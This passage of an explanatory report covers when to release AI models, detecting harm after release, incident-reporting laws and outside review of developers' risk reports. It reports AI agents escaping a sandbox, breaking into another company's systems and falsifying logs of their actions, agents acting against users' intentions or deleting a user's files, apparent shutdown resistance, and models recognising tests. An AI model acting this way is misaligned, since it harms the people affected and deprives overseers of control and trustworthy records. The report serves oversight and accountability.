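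The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI model. Suppose the model would bring a benefit *B* in each of two periods. With probability *p*, it has a flaw that will cause a harm *H* that nobody can undo. If the developer releases it now, the expected value is

2B − pH

If the developer waits for one period and learns for certain whether the flaw exists, it loses the first period's benefit and then releases the model only if it is sound. The expected value of waiting is

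(1 − p)B

With B = 1, p = 0.05 and H = 30, releasing now has an expected value of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and waiting has an expected value of 0.95. Waiting is better, even though the expected benefits of release (2) exceed the expected harm (1.5).

At these values of B and p, release has a positive expected value when H is below 40, but waiting is better when H is above 21. If H is between 21 and 40, a developer that asked only whether the benefits outweighed the risks would release too early.

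The result depends heavily on the harm being irreversible. If half of the harm came in each period, and the first half revealed the flaw in time for the developer to prevent the second, releasing now would be worth 1 − 0.05 × 15 + 0.95 = 1.2, more than the 0.95 from waiting. A developer can therefore reasonably release a model with correctable faults sooner than one with equally serious faults that it can't correct.

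### When waiting teaches nothing

The calculation assumes that the developer will learn about the flaw while it waits. But some harms appear only when people use the model, so the developer won't find them while nobody is using it. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the GPT-4o update, writing that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems.

If the developer learns nothing by waiting, waiting is worse than releasing the model at the start. After one period, the risk would still be 5% but only one period of benefit would remain, so release would be worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The developer would then do better never to release the model, which is worth 0, but releasing it at the start would have been worth 0.5.

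Most cases lie between perfect knowledge and none. Let *q* be the chance that tests during the waiting period find the flaw if it exists, and assume that they never raise a false alarm. The developer releases the model if the tests find nothing, so waiting is worth

(1 − p)B + p(1 − q)(B − H)

With the same numbers, this exceeds 0.5 only if q is above about 69%. AuditBench's agent averaged below that rate across its tools, even on the easiest group of models, so a few more months of testing may well not be enough.

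A developer could instead release the model to a small share of users first. If that group reveals the flaw, releasing to 1% of users in the first period has an expected value of 0.01 − 0.015 + 0.95 = 0.945, almost as good as waiting with perfect knowledge. OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update did not reveal its flaw. A trial of a few weeks also can't reveal a harm that takes two years to appear, however many people take part. A developer that releases model weights to 1% of users can't be confident that the weights won't spread further.

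Waiting has drawbacks outside the example too. If a model would help doctors diagnose a disease, each month of delay will leave some patients worse off, and some may die, which is as irreversible as any harm from the model. Unless rivals agree to wait as well, one of them may release an equally dangerous system in the meantime. The cautious developer would then have given up its own model's benefits without protecting the public from the harm.

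The answer also depends on numbers that nobody knows. With B = 1 and H = 30, waiting with perfect knowledge is better than release only if the chance of a flaw is above about 3.4%. No current test can reliably tell a 3% risk of an unfamiliar, slow harm from a 5% one. The example is therefore more useful for showing what a developer needs to argue than for deciding when to release. A developer that wants to release early should explain how it would reverse the harm it is most worried about, and one that wants to wait should explain what it expects to learn.

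Governments face a similar choice about when to make rules. Before the Medicare breach, AI companies in Australia could choose whether to report such incidents. On 10 November 2026, nearly five months after the breach, the government announced that it would make reporting mandatory and set up a regulator, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. By waiting, it learned which kind of incident the law needed to cover, but until the law takes effect, the public depends on companies choosing to report.

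### Gradual disempowerment, a contested case

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could slowly lose control over their future through many small steps with no single cause, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, competition will push companies and states to use it, and they will have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which can neglect their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them.

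The changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that grew rich from AI could use their money to influence laws, and AI-written media could make people more comfortable with the result. Each step might look sensible to whoever took it. By the time most people objected, they might have lost the economic and political influence needed to reverse the changes.

There are good reasons to doubt this would happen. People could still own the companies and the AI systems, and live on the profits. Voters could tax those profits, or reserve certain decisions for humans, while they still had the power to do so. AI systems that served their users well could warn them about what they were losing and help them organise against it. Earlier automation also replaced much human labour without ending democracy.

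Kulveit and colleagues would reply that ownership and votes are only as secure as the institutions that enforce them, and that earlier machines still left people other work that states and companies needed. That reply has some merit, but it depends on AI replacing human labour almost completely, which has not happened. The oil comparison is also weaker than it might seem, since Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has a sound basis for estimating how likely it is to end in a permanent loss of control.

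The early signs would also be ambiguous. A fall in wages as a share of national income would fit the theory, but it would also fit ordinary automation. An audit of one developer could not tell the two explanations apart. Researchers would need many years of data on wages, taxes and political influence, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would be losing the power to respond during those years.

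## Detecting harm after release

Detecting a harm soon after release requires knowing how people used an AI system and what happened to them afterwards. No source covers both well, because developers hold most of the usage data, while hospitals, employers and statistical offices hold most of the outcome data.

| Source | Who holds the data | How soon it can signal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
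| **Developers' logs and usage studies** | The developer | Minutes to weeks, if someone looks | What happens to users after the conversation; copies of a model that run elsewhere |
| **Incident reports** | The developer, then a regulator | Days or weeks after discovery | Harms below the legal threshold, or that nobody has recognised |
| **Public incident databases** | The groups that run them; anyone can search them | Soon after press coverage, which may come late | Slow, private and non-English cases |
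| **Users' own accounts** | Social media platforms | Days after users notice something | People who don't post; harms that users can't see |
| **Health and labour statistics** | Government agencies, hospitals, insurers | Months to years | Who used AI, and how |
| **Staged release with a comparison group** | The developer | The length of the trial | Harms slower than the trial |

### What developers can see

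Developers' own logs are usually the fastest source of evidence of harm after release. Mengesha and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate from October 2025 that about 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. No outsider could have produced this figure. As of May 2026, Google had not published an equivalent for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot. But OpenAI can't tell from its logs which of those people later went to hospital.

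Logs are more informative about agents, because the harm often consists of actions that the logs record. They are useful only if the agent hasn't altered them, and some agents did alter them in the Hugging Face attack. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should treat their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. Later that month, METR reported that two outside researchers had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

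Developers may also not disclose what they observe. An OpenAI employee told *TIME* that incidents related to the Hugging Face attack had been happening inside the company "for a while", according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

### Counting news stories

Two public databases collect AI incidents that reach the press. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that uses language models to search international news and lists over 17,000 incidents. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions and has over 1,600 reports.

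The number of entries is a poor guide to the number of incidents. One entry from August 2026, the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), covers break-ins by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. It is also common for one event to have many entries. When Mengesha and colleagues repeated their search for chatbot self-harm cases in the OECD's monitor, they found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, far too few to show a trend.

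### Mining Reddit for new harms

Users may describe a problem online long before a journalist writes about it. In October 2026, Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, published a method for finding such descriptions automatically. A language model first screened posts from all active Reddit communities in May and June 2026, and the researchers kept the 1,000 communities with the highest share of posts about AI harms. They collected 5.7 million posts from those communities, going back to January 2025. The model selected 575,000 that seemed to be about AI harms, summarised them, and extracted 1.6 million short descriptions of problems. After merging similar descriptions, it sorted the most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

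The researchers checked samples of the model's work by hand:

| Step | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Selecting posts** | 100 posts | 70% of selected posts were about AI harms; the model found 97% of the relevant posts in the sample |
| **Labelling details** | 94 posts | 80–100% correct for five of six features; 67% for who was using the AI tool |
| **Summarising** | 100 posts | 93% factual, 96% complete |
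| **Assigning categories** | 60 posts with 129 labels | 89% of labels correct |

The 97% is probably too optimistic. Half of the validation sample consisted of posts the model had rejected, and the published figures imply that it was wrong about one of those 50. In the full collection, it rejected up to nine posts for every one it selected. If one in 50 of those rejections was also wrong, the model missed about 100,000 relevant posts and found about 80% of all relevant posts. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single error.

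The results are still a useful guide to what deserves a closer look. Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with an expert list of 24 AI risks from MIT. The categories fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the concentration of power, which individual users seldom write about. They also found complaints that the MIT list lacked, such as delivery drivers' accounts of unpredictable pay algorithms. Reports of agents taking unapproved actions increased steeply in early 2026. In one, an agent deleted a user's entire home directory.

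Rowe and colleagues say their method shortens detection time from months to days, but they did not test this. Their clearest example is two spikes in posts from people grieving for an AI companion, in August 2025 and February 2026. Both coincided with OpenAI withdrawing GPT-4o, which was already public knowledge. A better test would run the method on old posts about a harm that was unknown at the time and check whether it raised an alarm before journalists or developers did.

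The researchers chose communities based on what they discussed in May and June 2026, so the collection favours topics that were prominent at the end of the period. This may explain some of the growth over the 18 months.

### Harm per use

To tell whether a rise in reports reflects greater danger or just wider use, Mengesha and colleagues estimate total harm and exposure for two periods, then divide harm by exposure to get the harm per use in each period.

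They begin with a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. They then estimate both quantities from the best evidence available. Direct measurements from an authoritative source are best, followed by combinations of partial sources, then expert judgement. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the method gives no estimate. Otherwise, the two trends place the harm in one of four categories:

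| | Harm per use falls | Harm per use rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | *Mitigating*: safeguards may be working, so keep watching | *Escalating*: investigate and act urgently |
| **Exposure falls** | *Receding*: further action may be unnecessary | *Concentrating*: protect the smaller group still at risk |

A harm is *unclassifiable* if the evidence can't establish both trends.

They applied this to the same American self-harm conversations, counting a reply as harmful if it encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

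| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conversations seeking support** | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| **Conversations with a harmful reply** | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| **Share with a harmful reply** | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

The number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million while harm per use fell, so the category is *mitigating*. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous, but they would miss the increase if they looked only at the rate.

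These numbers are much less reliable than they look. To estimate exposure, Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% to the users of every major chatbot in both years. They multiplied the result by the share of undesirable replies, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Those shares come from OpenAI's own ratings of its models on challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm. Undesirable replies may be less common in ordinary conversations, and other companies' chatbots may not have improved at the same time. Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, could have become more dangerous without changing the estimate.

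The improvement in harm per use therefore comes entirely from one developer's tests of its own products. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium and assign weights of 59% to *mitigating*, 32% to *unclassifiable* and 10% to *escalating*. But their calculation of these weights treats the errors in harm and exposure as independent, although they calculated one from the other. If they overestimated the number of conversations in 2025 by a third, they also overestimated the number of harmful ones by a third, and the rate would not change. The percentages capture little of the more important uncertainty about whether OpenAI's ratings apply to other developers' products.

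The method works less well for deliberate misuse. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attacks usually go unreported, so there is no good measure of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

### How many users it takes

Health and labour statistics avoid some of these problems because they count outcomes directly, including those of people who never complain. But they are slow, and they rarely record whether someone used AI. In England and Wales, for example, a registrar can record a death as suicide only after an inquest, which often takes months. Employment figures may show fewer jobs for young programmers, but not whether AI, high interest rates or earlier overhiring caused the fall.

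Suppose researchers could follow a chatbot's users and count how many suffered a certain crisis. They know the background rate is 10 per 100,000 people a year and want to detect a 20% increase. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real.

Let E be the number of cases they would expect without any effect, and r the proportional increase. The chatbot would add about rE cases, while the count would vary by chance by about √E. For the chosen error rates, the added cases must be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 times the chance variation:

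rE = 2.487 × √E, so E = (2.487 / r)² ≈ 6.2 / r²

For r = 0.2, this gives about 155 expected cases. At 10 cases per 100,000 people a year, reaching that number takes 1.55 million user-years. One user-year is one person using the product for a year.

| Increase to detect | Expected cases needed | User-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 250,000 |
| **20%** | **155** | **1.55 million** |
| 5% | 2,500 | 25 million |
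| 1% | 62,000 | 620 million |

(The formula is slightly optimistic because a higher rate also brings more chance variation. Allowing for this raises the 155 to about 165.)

A chatbot with 800 million users accumulates 1.55 million user-years in about 17 hours, so if someone recorded the outcomes, sample size would rarely limit the detection of harm.

Confounding is a much bigger problem. People who confide in a chatbot may be lonelier or more distressed than average, so their rate might have been 12 per 100,000 without it, compared with a national average of 10. The researchers would then find a 20% increase that the chatbot had not caused, and more data would only make them more confident in the wrong answer. They could also miss a real harm if users' rate would otherwise have been 8.3, because a chatbot that raised it by 20% would only bring it to the national average.

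Researchers can adjust for age, sex and past illness if their records include them, but few records include loneliness. The order of events can also be misleading, since some people start using a chatbot heavily because a crisis has begun.

Harm to a minority of users is also easy to miss in an average. If one user in ten relies on the chatbot for emotional support, a 20% increase in harm among them is a 2% increase among all users. Detecting it takes 100 times as much data, or 155 million user-years. In a sample that large, a slight error in the background rate could hide the effect or be mistaken for it.

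### Staged release with a comparison group

A developer can avoid most confounding by choosing at random who gets a new version first. When the random groups are large, differences between users, such as loneliness, nearly balance out, including those nobody has measured. If the developer gave the new version to 1% of 800 million users, that group would accumulate 1.55 million user-years in about ten weeks. The other 99% would provide the background rate.

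This works well for outcomes that appear in the developer's own logs, such as signs of distress in later conversations. To measure hospital admissions or job losses, the developer would have to survey users or, with their consent, link their accounts to other records. Users who agreed might differ from those who refused, but random assignment would still make the comparison fair among participants, provided the new version did not affect who agreed.

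The comparison also shows only how two versions differ, so if both make people equally dependent, the trial will find no difference. A trial long enough to catch a slow harm is hard to run because the developer would probably replace the new version several times before the trial ended. Such trials are therefore a good way to catch the next sycophantic update, if the developer measures sycophancy, but a poor way to catch slow dependence on chatbots in general.

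### What drug regulators have

Drug regulators have dealt with similar problems for decades. A trial with a few thousand patients can't reliably reveal a side effect that affects one person in 50,000, so monitoring continues after approval. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, and manufacturers have to pass on the serious ones they learn about.

Regulators can look for warning signs in these reports without knowing how many people took the drug. If 5% of the reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% for other drugs, regulators have a reason to investigate. They can then check medical and insurance records. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can use its Sentinel system to search such records and see who received a drug and what illnesses followed.

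Even this system finds some harms much more easily than others. Doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects in 1961, about four years after it went on sale, partly because the limb defects it caused were otherwise extremely rare. The painkiller Vioxx increased the risk of heart attacks, which are common, so no individual case looked suspicious. Merck withdrew it in 2004, five years after approval, when a randomised trial confirmed the danger. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot is more like a heart attack in someone taking Vioxx, because it could have had many other causes.

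AI monitoring lacks most of what made those discoveries possible. A prescription records the drug, dose and date, but a chatbot can change overnight without users knowing which version they have. Doctors seldom ask patients about chatbots, and hospitals have no standard place to record the answer. No AI regulator can routinely compare AI use with later illness. Mengesha and colleagues count drug-safety registries among the strongest sources of evidence but found no equivalent for chatbots and self-harm.

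Some of the gaps would be easy to close. Developers could publish dated version histories, and doctors could ask about chatbot use after a suicide attempt. Linking conversations to medical records is much harder to justify, since both are very private. An independent body could hold the linked data and release only totals, but users would have to trust it, and the harm from a leak would be hard to reverse.

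### What companies must report

Developers have to report few of the harms they discover. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires them to report what it calls critical safety incidents. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a developer must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

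The threshold is very high. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds of incident:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury

A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The San Francisco news site Mission Local also includes dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, but only if it occurs outside an evaluation.

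The Hugging Face attack fell outside all of these. It caused no known deaths or injuries and was not a catastrophe on that scale. Some agents falsified records of their actions, but the attack began in an evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A state official confirmed at an August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

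The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, but excluding evaluations makes little sense once an agent has left the test and broken into another company's systems. The law also doesn't cover the near misses that are most useful for prevention. Aviation authorities collect reports of near-collisions so they can learn from them before anyone dies.

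Even an incident that meets the threshold may stay out of public view, since reports go to the state. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Researchers may therefore learn how many incidents occurred but not which models were involved. The same law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update certain definitions, which gives the state an early opportunity to lower the threshold.

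Other laws have similar gaps. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, also covers only a few frontier developers and very serious events. Under the EU's AI Act, reports about high-risk systems will go to national authorities, and reports about the most capable general-purpose models will go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish the two sets, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms most people would call serious. In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would create a national standard for reporting potential catastrophic-risk incidents, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. None of these measures would produce much data on slow, widespread harms such as emotional dependence.

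### Finding the cause of an incident

A report that an agent broke into a company doesn't explain why the agent did so or whether it would do so again. On 28 July 2026, METR proposed that developers log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth. METR had already counted 44 incidents across four developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

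The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks such investigations should establish whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. Investigators would need to run the models involved, recreate the situation, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower first investigations to establish basic facts sooner.

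Recreating the situation matters because an alarming action can have an innocent explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* discusses a test in which a model seemed to resist being shut down while it was solving maths problems. The model was confused about which instruction took priority, and the resistance disappeared when the researchers told it to put the shutdown instruction first. A developer that had attributed the resistance to a desire for self-preservation would have tried to fix the wrong problem.

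*Model Incrimination* turns this kind of check into a two-step method. Investigators read the model's written reasoning for possible explanations, then change the situation to test each one. For example, if an agent seems to have cheated because its task was impossible, they can make the task possible and see whether it still cheats. Since nobody can check a model's true motive directly, the method relies on several independent experiments supporting the same explanation.

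The Hugging Face investigators could do the first step for the main model but not the second, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Their account of what the agents wanted is therefore a well-informed hypothesis that nobody has tested on that model.

A voluntary process can't prevent this from happening again. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents, has staff able to examine the systems involved, and can work with outside groups such as METR. To help find causes, it would also need the power to make a developer preserve the model.

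## What developers disclose, and how outsiders check it

Because the law requires developers to report so few incidents, most of what the public knows about a frontier model's risks comes from documents its developer chose to write. Developers publish three main kinds.

| Document | When it appears | What it contains | What readers can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System card** | With a new model | Test results on abilities, safeguards and behaviour, sometimes including outsiders' results | Scores on public tests, by rerunning them on the released model | Results from versions without safeguards; that the developer left out no bad results |
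| **Safety framework** | Before the models it covers, with later revisions | Thresholds for dangerous abilities, and the safeguards each one calls for | Whether the thresholds changed between versions | Whether staff follow it |
| **Risk report** | Every three to six months at Anthropic | An argument about how dangerous the company's models are, including unreleased ones | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises | Most of the premises |

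The developer's own staff write these documents. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern for the company's later reports. Four people wrote the main text, two others reviewed it internally, and METR reviewed it externally. At OpenAI, David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for each major launch until he resigned in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes Robinson's view that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". His criticism is of the companies' conduct and doesn't show that anything in the reports was false. But a system card presents the company's position, which may differ from its drafters' private judgement.

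A model that a developer uses only internally may never get a system card. The public learned about Anthropic's Model 2 from the risk report of August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the model was more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that Anthropic's staff used it heavily.

A risk report also differs from a system card in that it presents an argument. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends eight main claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the third is that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. The third claim rests partly on tests of the models' behaviour. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken that evidence. A reader can therefore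 find a weak point in the argument without special access, but can't rerun the tests on Model 2.

### Omission, selection and vagueness

Anthropic disclosed one omission itself in the August report. The company uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they did not cover its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report (2026)*, a blogger's reading of the report, adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and downgraded a past risk rating because of it.

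Readers of Anthropic's earlier documents could not have discovered this gap, and Anthropic could not have disclosed it because it didn't know about it. Outsiders can't tell an honest omission like this from a dishonest one. An auditor who checked the filters only in the customer-facing product would also have missed the gap.

Experts can more easily notice when a risk report omits an argument than when it omits a fact. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model that starts with largely benign motivations could develop dangerous ones while in use, and that these could become widespread. Redwood considers this the most plausible route to consistently hostile models in the near future. It didn't need secret data to find that Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos dealt with the problem reasonably well and that other companies'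 reports did not.

Selective reporting is harder to spot. Suppose a new model is no safer than the old one, and the developer compares them on 20 independent tests. Each test is then like a coin toss. The chance that at least five favour the new model is

1 − (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2²⁰ ≈ 99.4%

A developer can almost always publish five true results that make its new model look safer. Readers can guard against this only if they know how many tests the developer ran, or if the developer named the tests in advance.

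Even a full set of results may not support the claim a company bases on it. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic as explaining that a "safer" model is one that "scored better on a set of evals someone built". A model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail people in a crisis.

Other claims are too vague to be proved wrong. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Readers can't tell whether that means the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold. Both ratings are consistent with nothing terrible happening, and even a catastrophe wouldn't strictly refute either, since unlikely things sometimes happen. A figure such as "less than 1 in 1,000 a year" would be uncertain, but other experts could dispute it, and readers could compare it with the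 figure in the next report.

### Scoring the disclosures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., December 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. It gives one point for each of 100 indicators, which cover how a company builds its model, what the model is like, and how people use it. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and Stanford HAI reports that neither disclosed anything about its training data, its models' risks or what it did to reduce those risks.

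The 18-point fall overstates how much companies have reduced their disclosure. The researchers changed the indicators between the two editions and assessed a somewhat different group of companies. All the companies in the 2024 edition submitted their own reports. In 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), only seven did, and the researchers compiled the other six reports, including those for Anthropic and xAI. The scores also describe models that have since been replaced, such as Claude 4 and Grok 3.

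The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, tries to grade safety more directly. For its AI Safety Index of December 2025, a panel of independent experts considered evidence on 35 indicators, which the institute had gathered from public sources and a questionnaire to the companies. They graded eight companies from A to F in six areas:

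- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems that surpass people.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* is designed to measure disclosure rather than safety, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean that its model is safer than Anthropic's. A company also earns as many points for one disclosure about energy use as for one about dangerous abilities, which makes the total a weak indicator of catastrophic risk.

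The objection is more damaging to the Safety Index. Its experts judge substance, as their low marks for existential safety show, but they have to rely largely on what companies choose to reveal. A careful company that publishes little will get a poor grade, while a company that describes careful procedures and ignores them may get a good one. OpenAI shared the top grade on the Safety Index but scored below average on the Transparency Index, which shows how far the two measures can diverge. Both indexes are useful for showing which companies give outsiders something to check, but someone still has to verify what the companies disclose.

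### The August report and METR's two reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the 2025 pilot. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. Two months later, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR accepted that conclusion, but on the basis of other evidence.

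Anthropic published its next report on 14 August. It was 186 pages long and covered the company's models up to 15 July. METR reviewed two of its chapters separately.

| | Misalignment, 20 October | Automated research, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| **What METR could see** | Anthropic's internal version of the report, and nothing else | A private version of the report and extensive internal data |
| **What Anthropic cut** | Nothing | Some non-public information, with METR free to say whether it mattered |
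| **Where METR agreed** | The risk was low | The risk of catastrophe from the July models was low |
| **Where it did not** | Parts of the method | Whether the models had crossed an early-warning threshold |

The October review was the weaker check because Jurkovic and colleagues could judge the internal report's argument but could not compare it with logs or training records. If Anthropic's staff had misunderstood their own monitoring data, the reviewers would probably have repeated the mistake. The verdict in the table follows a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which sums up METR's position as doubting the method but agreeing that the risk was low.

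For the November review, METR could draw on its eleven-week study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic's threshold for when automated research may start to become a problem is progress twice as fast as it was before AI began to speed it up. In August, Anthropic said its models had not reached this threshold, although it was less confident than before. METR thought it plausible that they had.

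The two sides could disagree because the threshold is fairly specific. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's central estimate as about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, so the data fit either answer. If only the part of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI counts (its guess was 80%), the factor is roughly 1 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.8, which is below the threshold. But METR's baseline period ran until October 2025, and AI may already have been speeding up the work by then. If so, the factor would be higher when measured against a period before AI helped. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports that METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade.

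"Plausible" therefore seems the right word, though Ajeya Cotra of METR was more definite. After reading her colleagues' report, she wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, in a comment that Mowshowitz also quotes. This is consistent with METR's agreement that the risk was low, since an early-warning threshold is useful only if a company reaches it before the danger becomes serious.

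Readers of the public report alone would have known that Anthropic was less sure than in February, and that its best tests of research ability had become too easy to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. They could not have estimated the pace of progress themselves. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

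Anthropic had also revised the threshold for automated research since its previous report. It disclosed the change, but a reader who compared only the two reports' verdicts could have assumed that both used the same standard.

However, METR published its doubts twelve weeks after the risk report and sixteen weeks after the date the assessment applied to. If a company's progress is accelerating, an outside opinion on its July models may have little bearing on the models its staff are using in November.

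The prospect of an outside check can also improve a company's own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the fourth break-in, which its first review had missed, after it began collecting transcripts to share with METR but before METR had examined anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. It found no other case of similar or worse severity.

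### What reporting standards ask for

Readers can spot omissions more easily with a list of what developers should report. In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed such a list, called STREAM, as a standard for reporting evaluations in system cards and similar documents. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The first version covers tests of models' chemical and biological abilities.

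Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 45% on a virology test. Under STREAM, the developer would also explain

- which threat the test is relevant to, and how
- what the questions look like and how the developer graded the answers
- which version of the model took the test, and how hard the testers tried to bring out its full ability
- how the results varied and how human experts did on the same questions
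- what the developer concluded, and what result would have changed its mind.

The last item, a threshold for concern set in advance, is especially valuable. If experts score 22% on a test, a model's score of 45% looks alarming. A developer that had set its threshold at 40% before testing could not easily explain the result away. If it chose the threshold afterwards, it could call almost any score acceptable.

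STREAM mainly describes the test. Audit cards, which Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed in 2025, describe the circumstances of an audit. They record who the auditors were, any conflicts of interest, what the auditors examined, their methods, and the access and resources they had. The cards also record what protected the process from interference and how others could review the results. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the existing evaluation reports they examined left out important parts of this context.

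METR's review of 20 October already provides much of this information. Jurkovic and colleagues state near the top that they saw only the internal report, that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, and that the edits they made after Anthropic's feedback changed no conclusions. From this, readers can quickly tell that the check was limited. Without these statements, they could easily mistake it for the deeper investigation of 5 November.

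Neither standard guarantees that a report is true, since a dishonest developer could fill in every field of the STREAM template with invented numbers. But it would have to invent many details that fit together, and an auditor with access to the records could check each one. The standards also make vagueness easy to expose, since a developer that cannot say what result would have worried it has probably not thought about the question.

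### Publishing or keeping secrets

The best argument for publication is that many people can look for different things. Most press coverage of the August report led with the higher misalignment rating or Model 2. The Next Web wrote instead about the gap in the biological filters, which it considered more serious. Redwood looked for a missing threat, and others compared the report with February's. No single auditor is likely to have all these interests, and Anthropic could not choose its readers. Publishing a claim can also expose a company to legal penalties if the claim proves false.

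Preparing a disclosure can also change what a company does. For example, staff who have to explain how a filter works may check whether it is on. This effect is hard to measure, but it is consistent with how Anthropic found the fourth incident.

However, some of the most relevant evidence would be dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could serve as instructions. Published test questions can end up in training data and ruin the test. Detailed descriptions of monitoring could help an attacker, or a future model trained on those descriptions, avoid it. Transcripts may also contain private conversations, and training methods are valuable to competitors.

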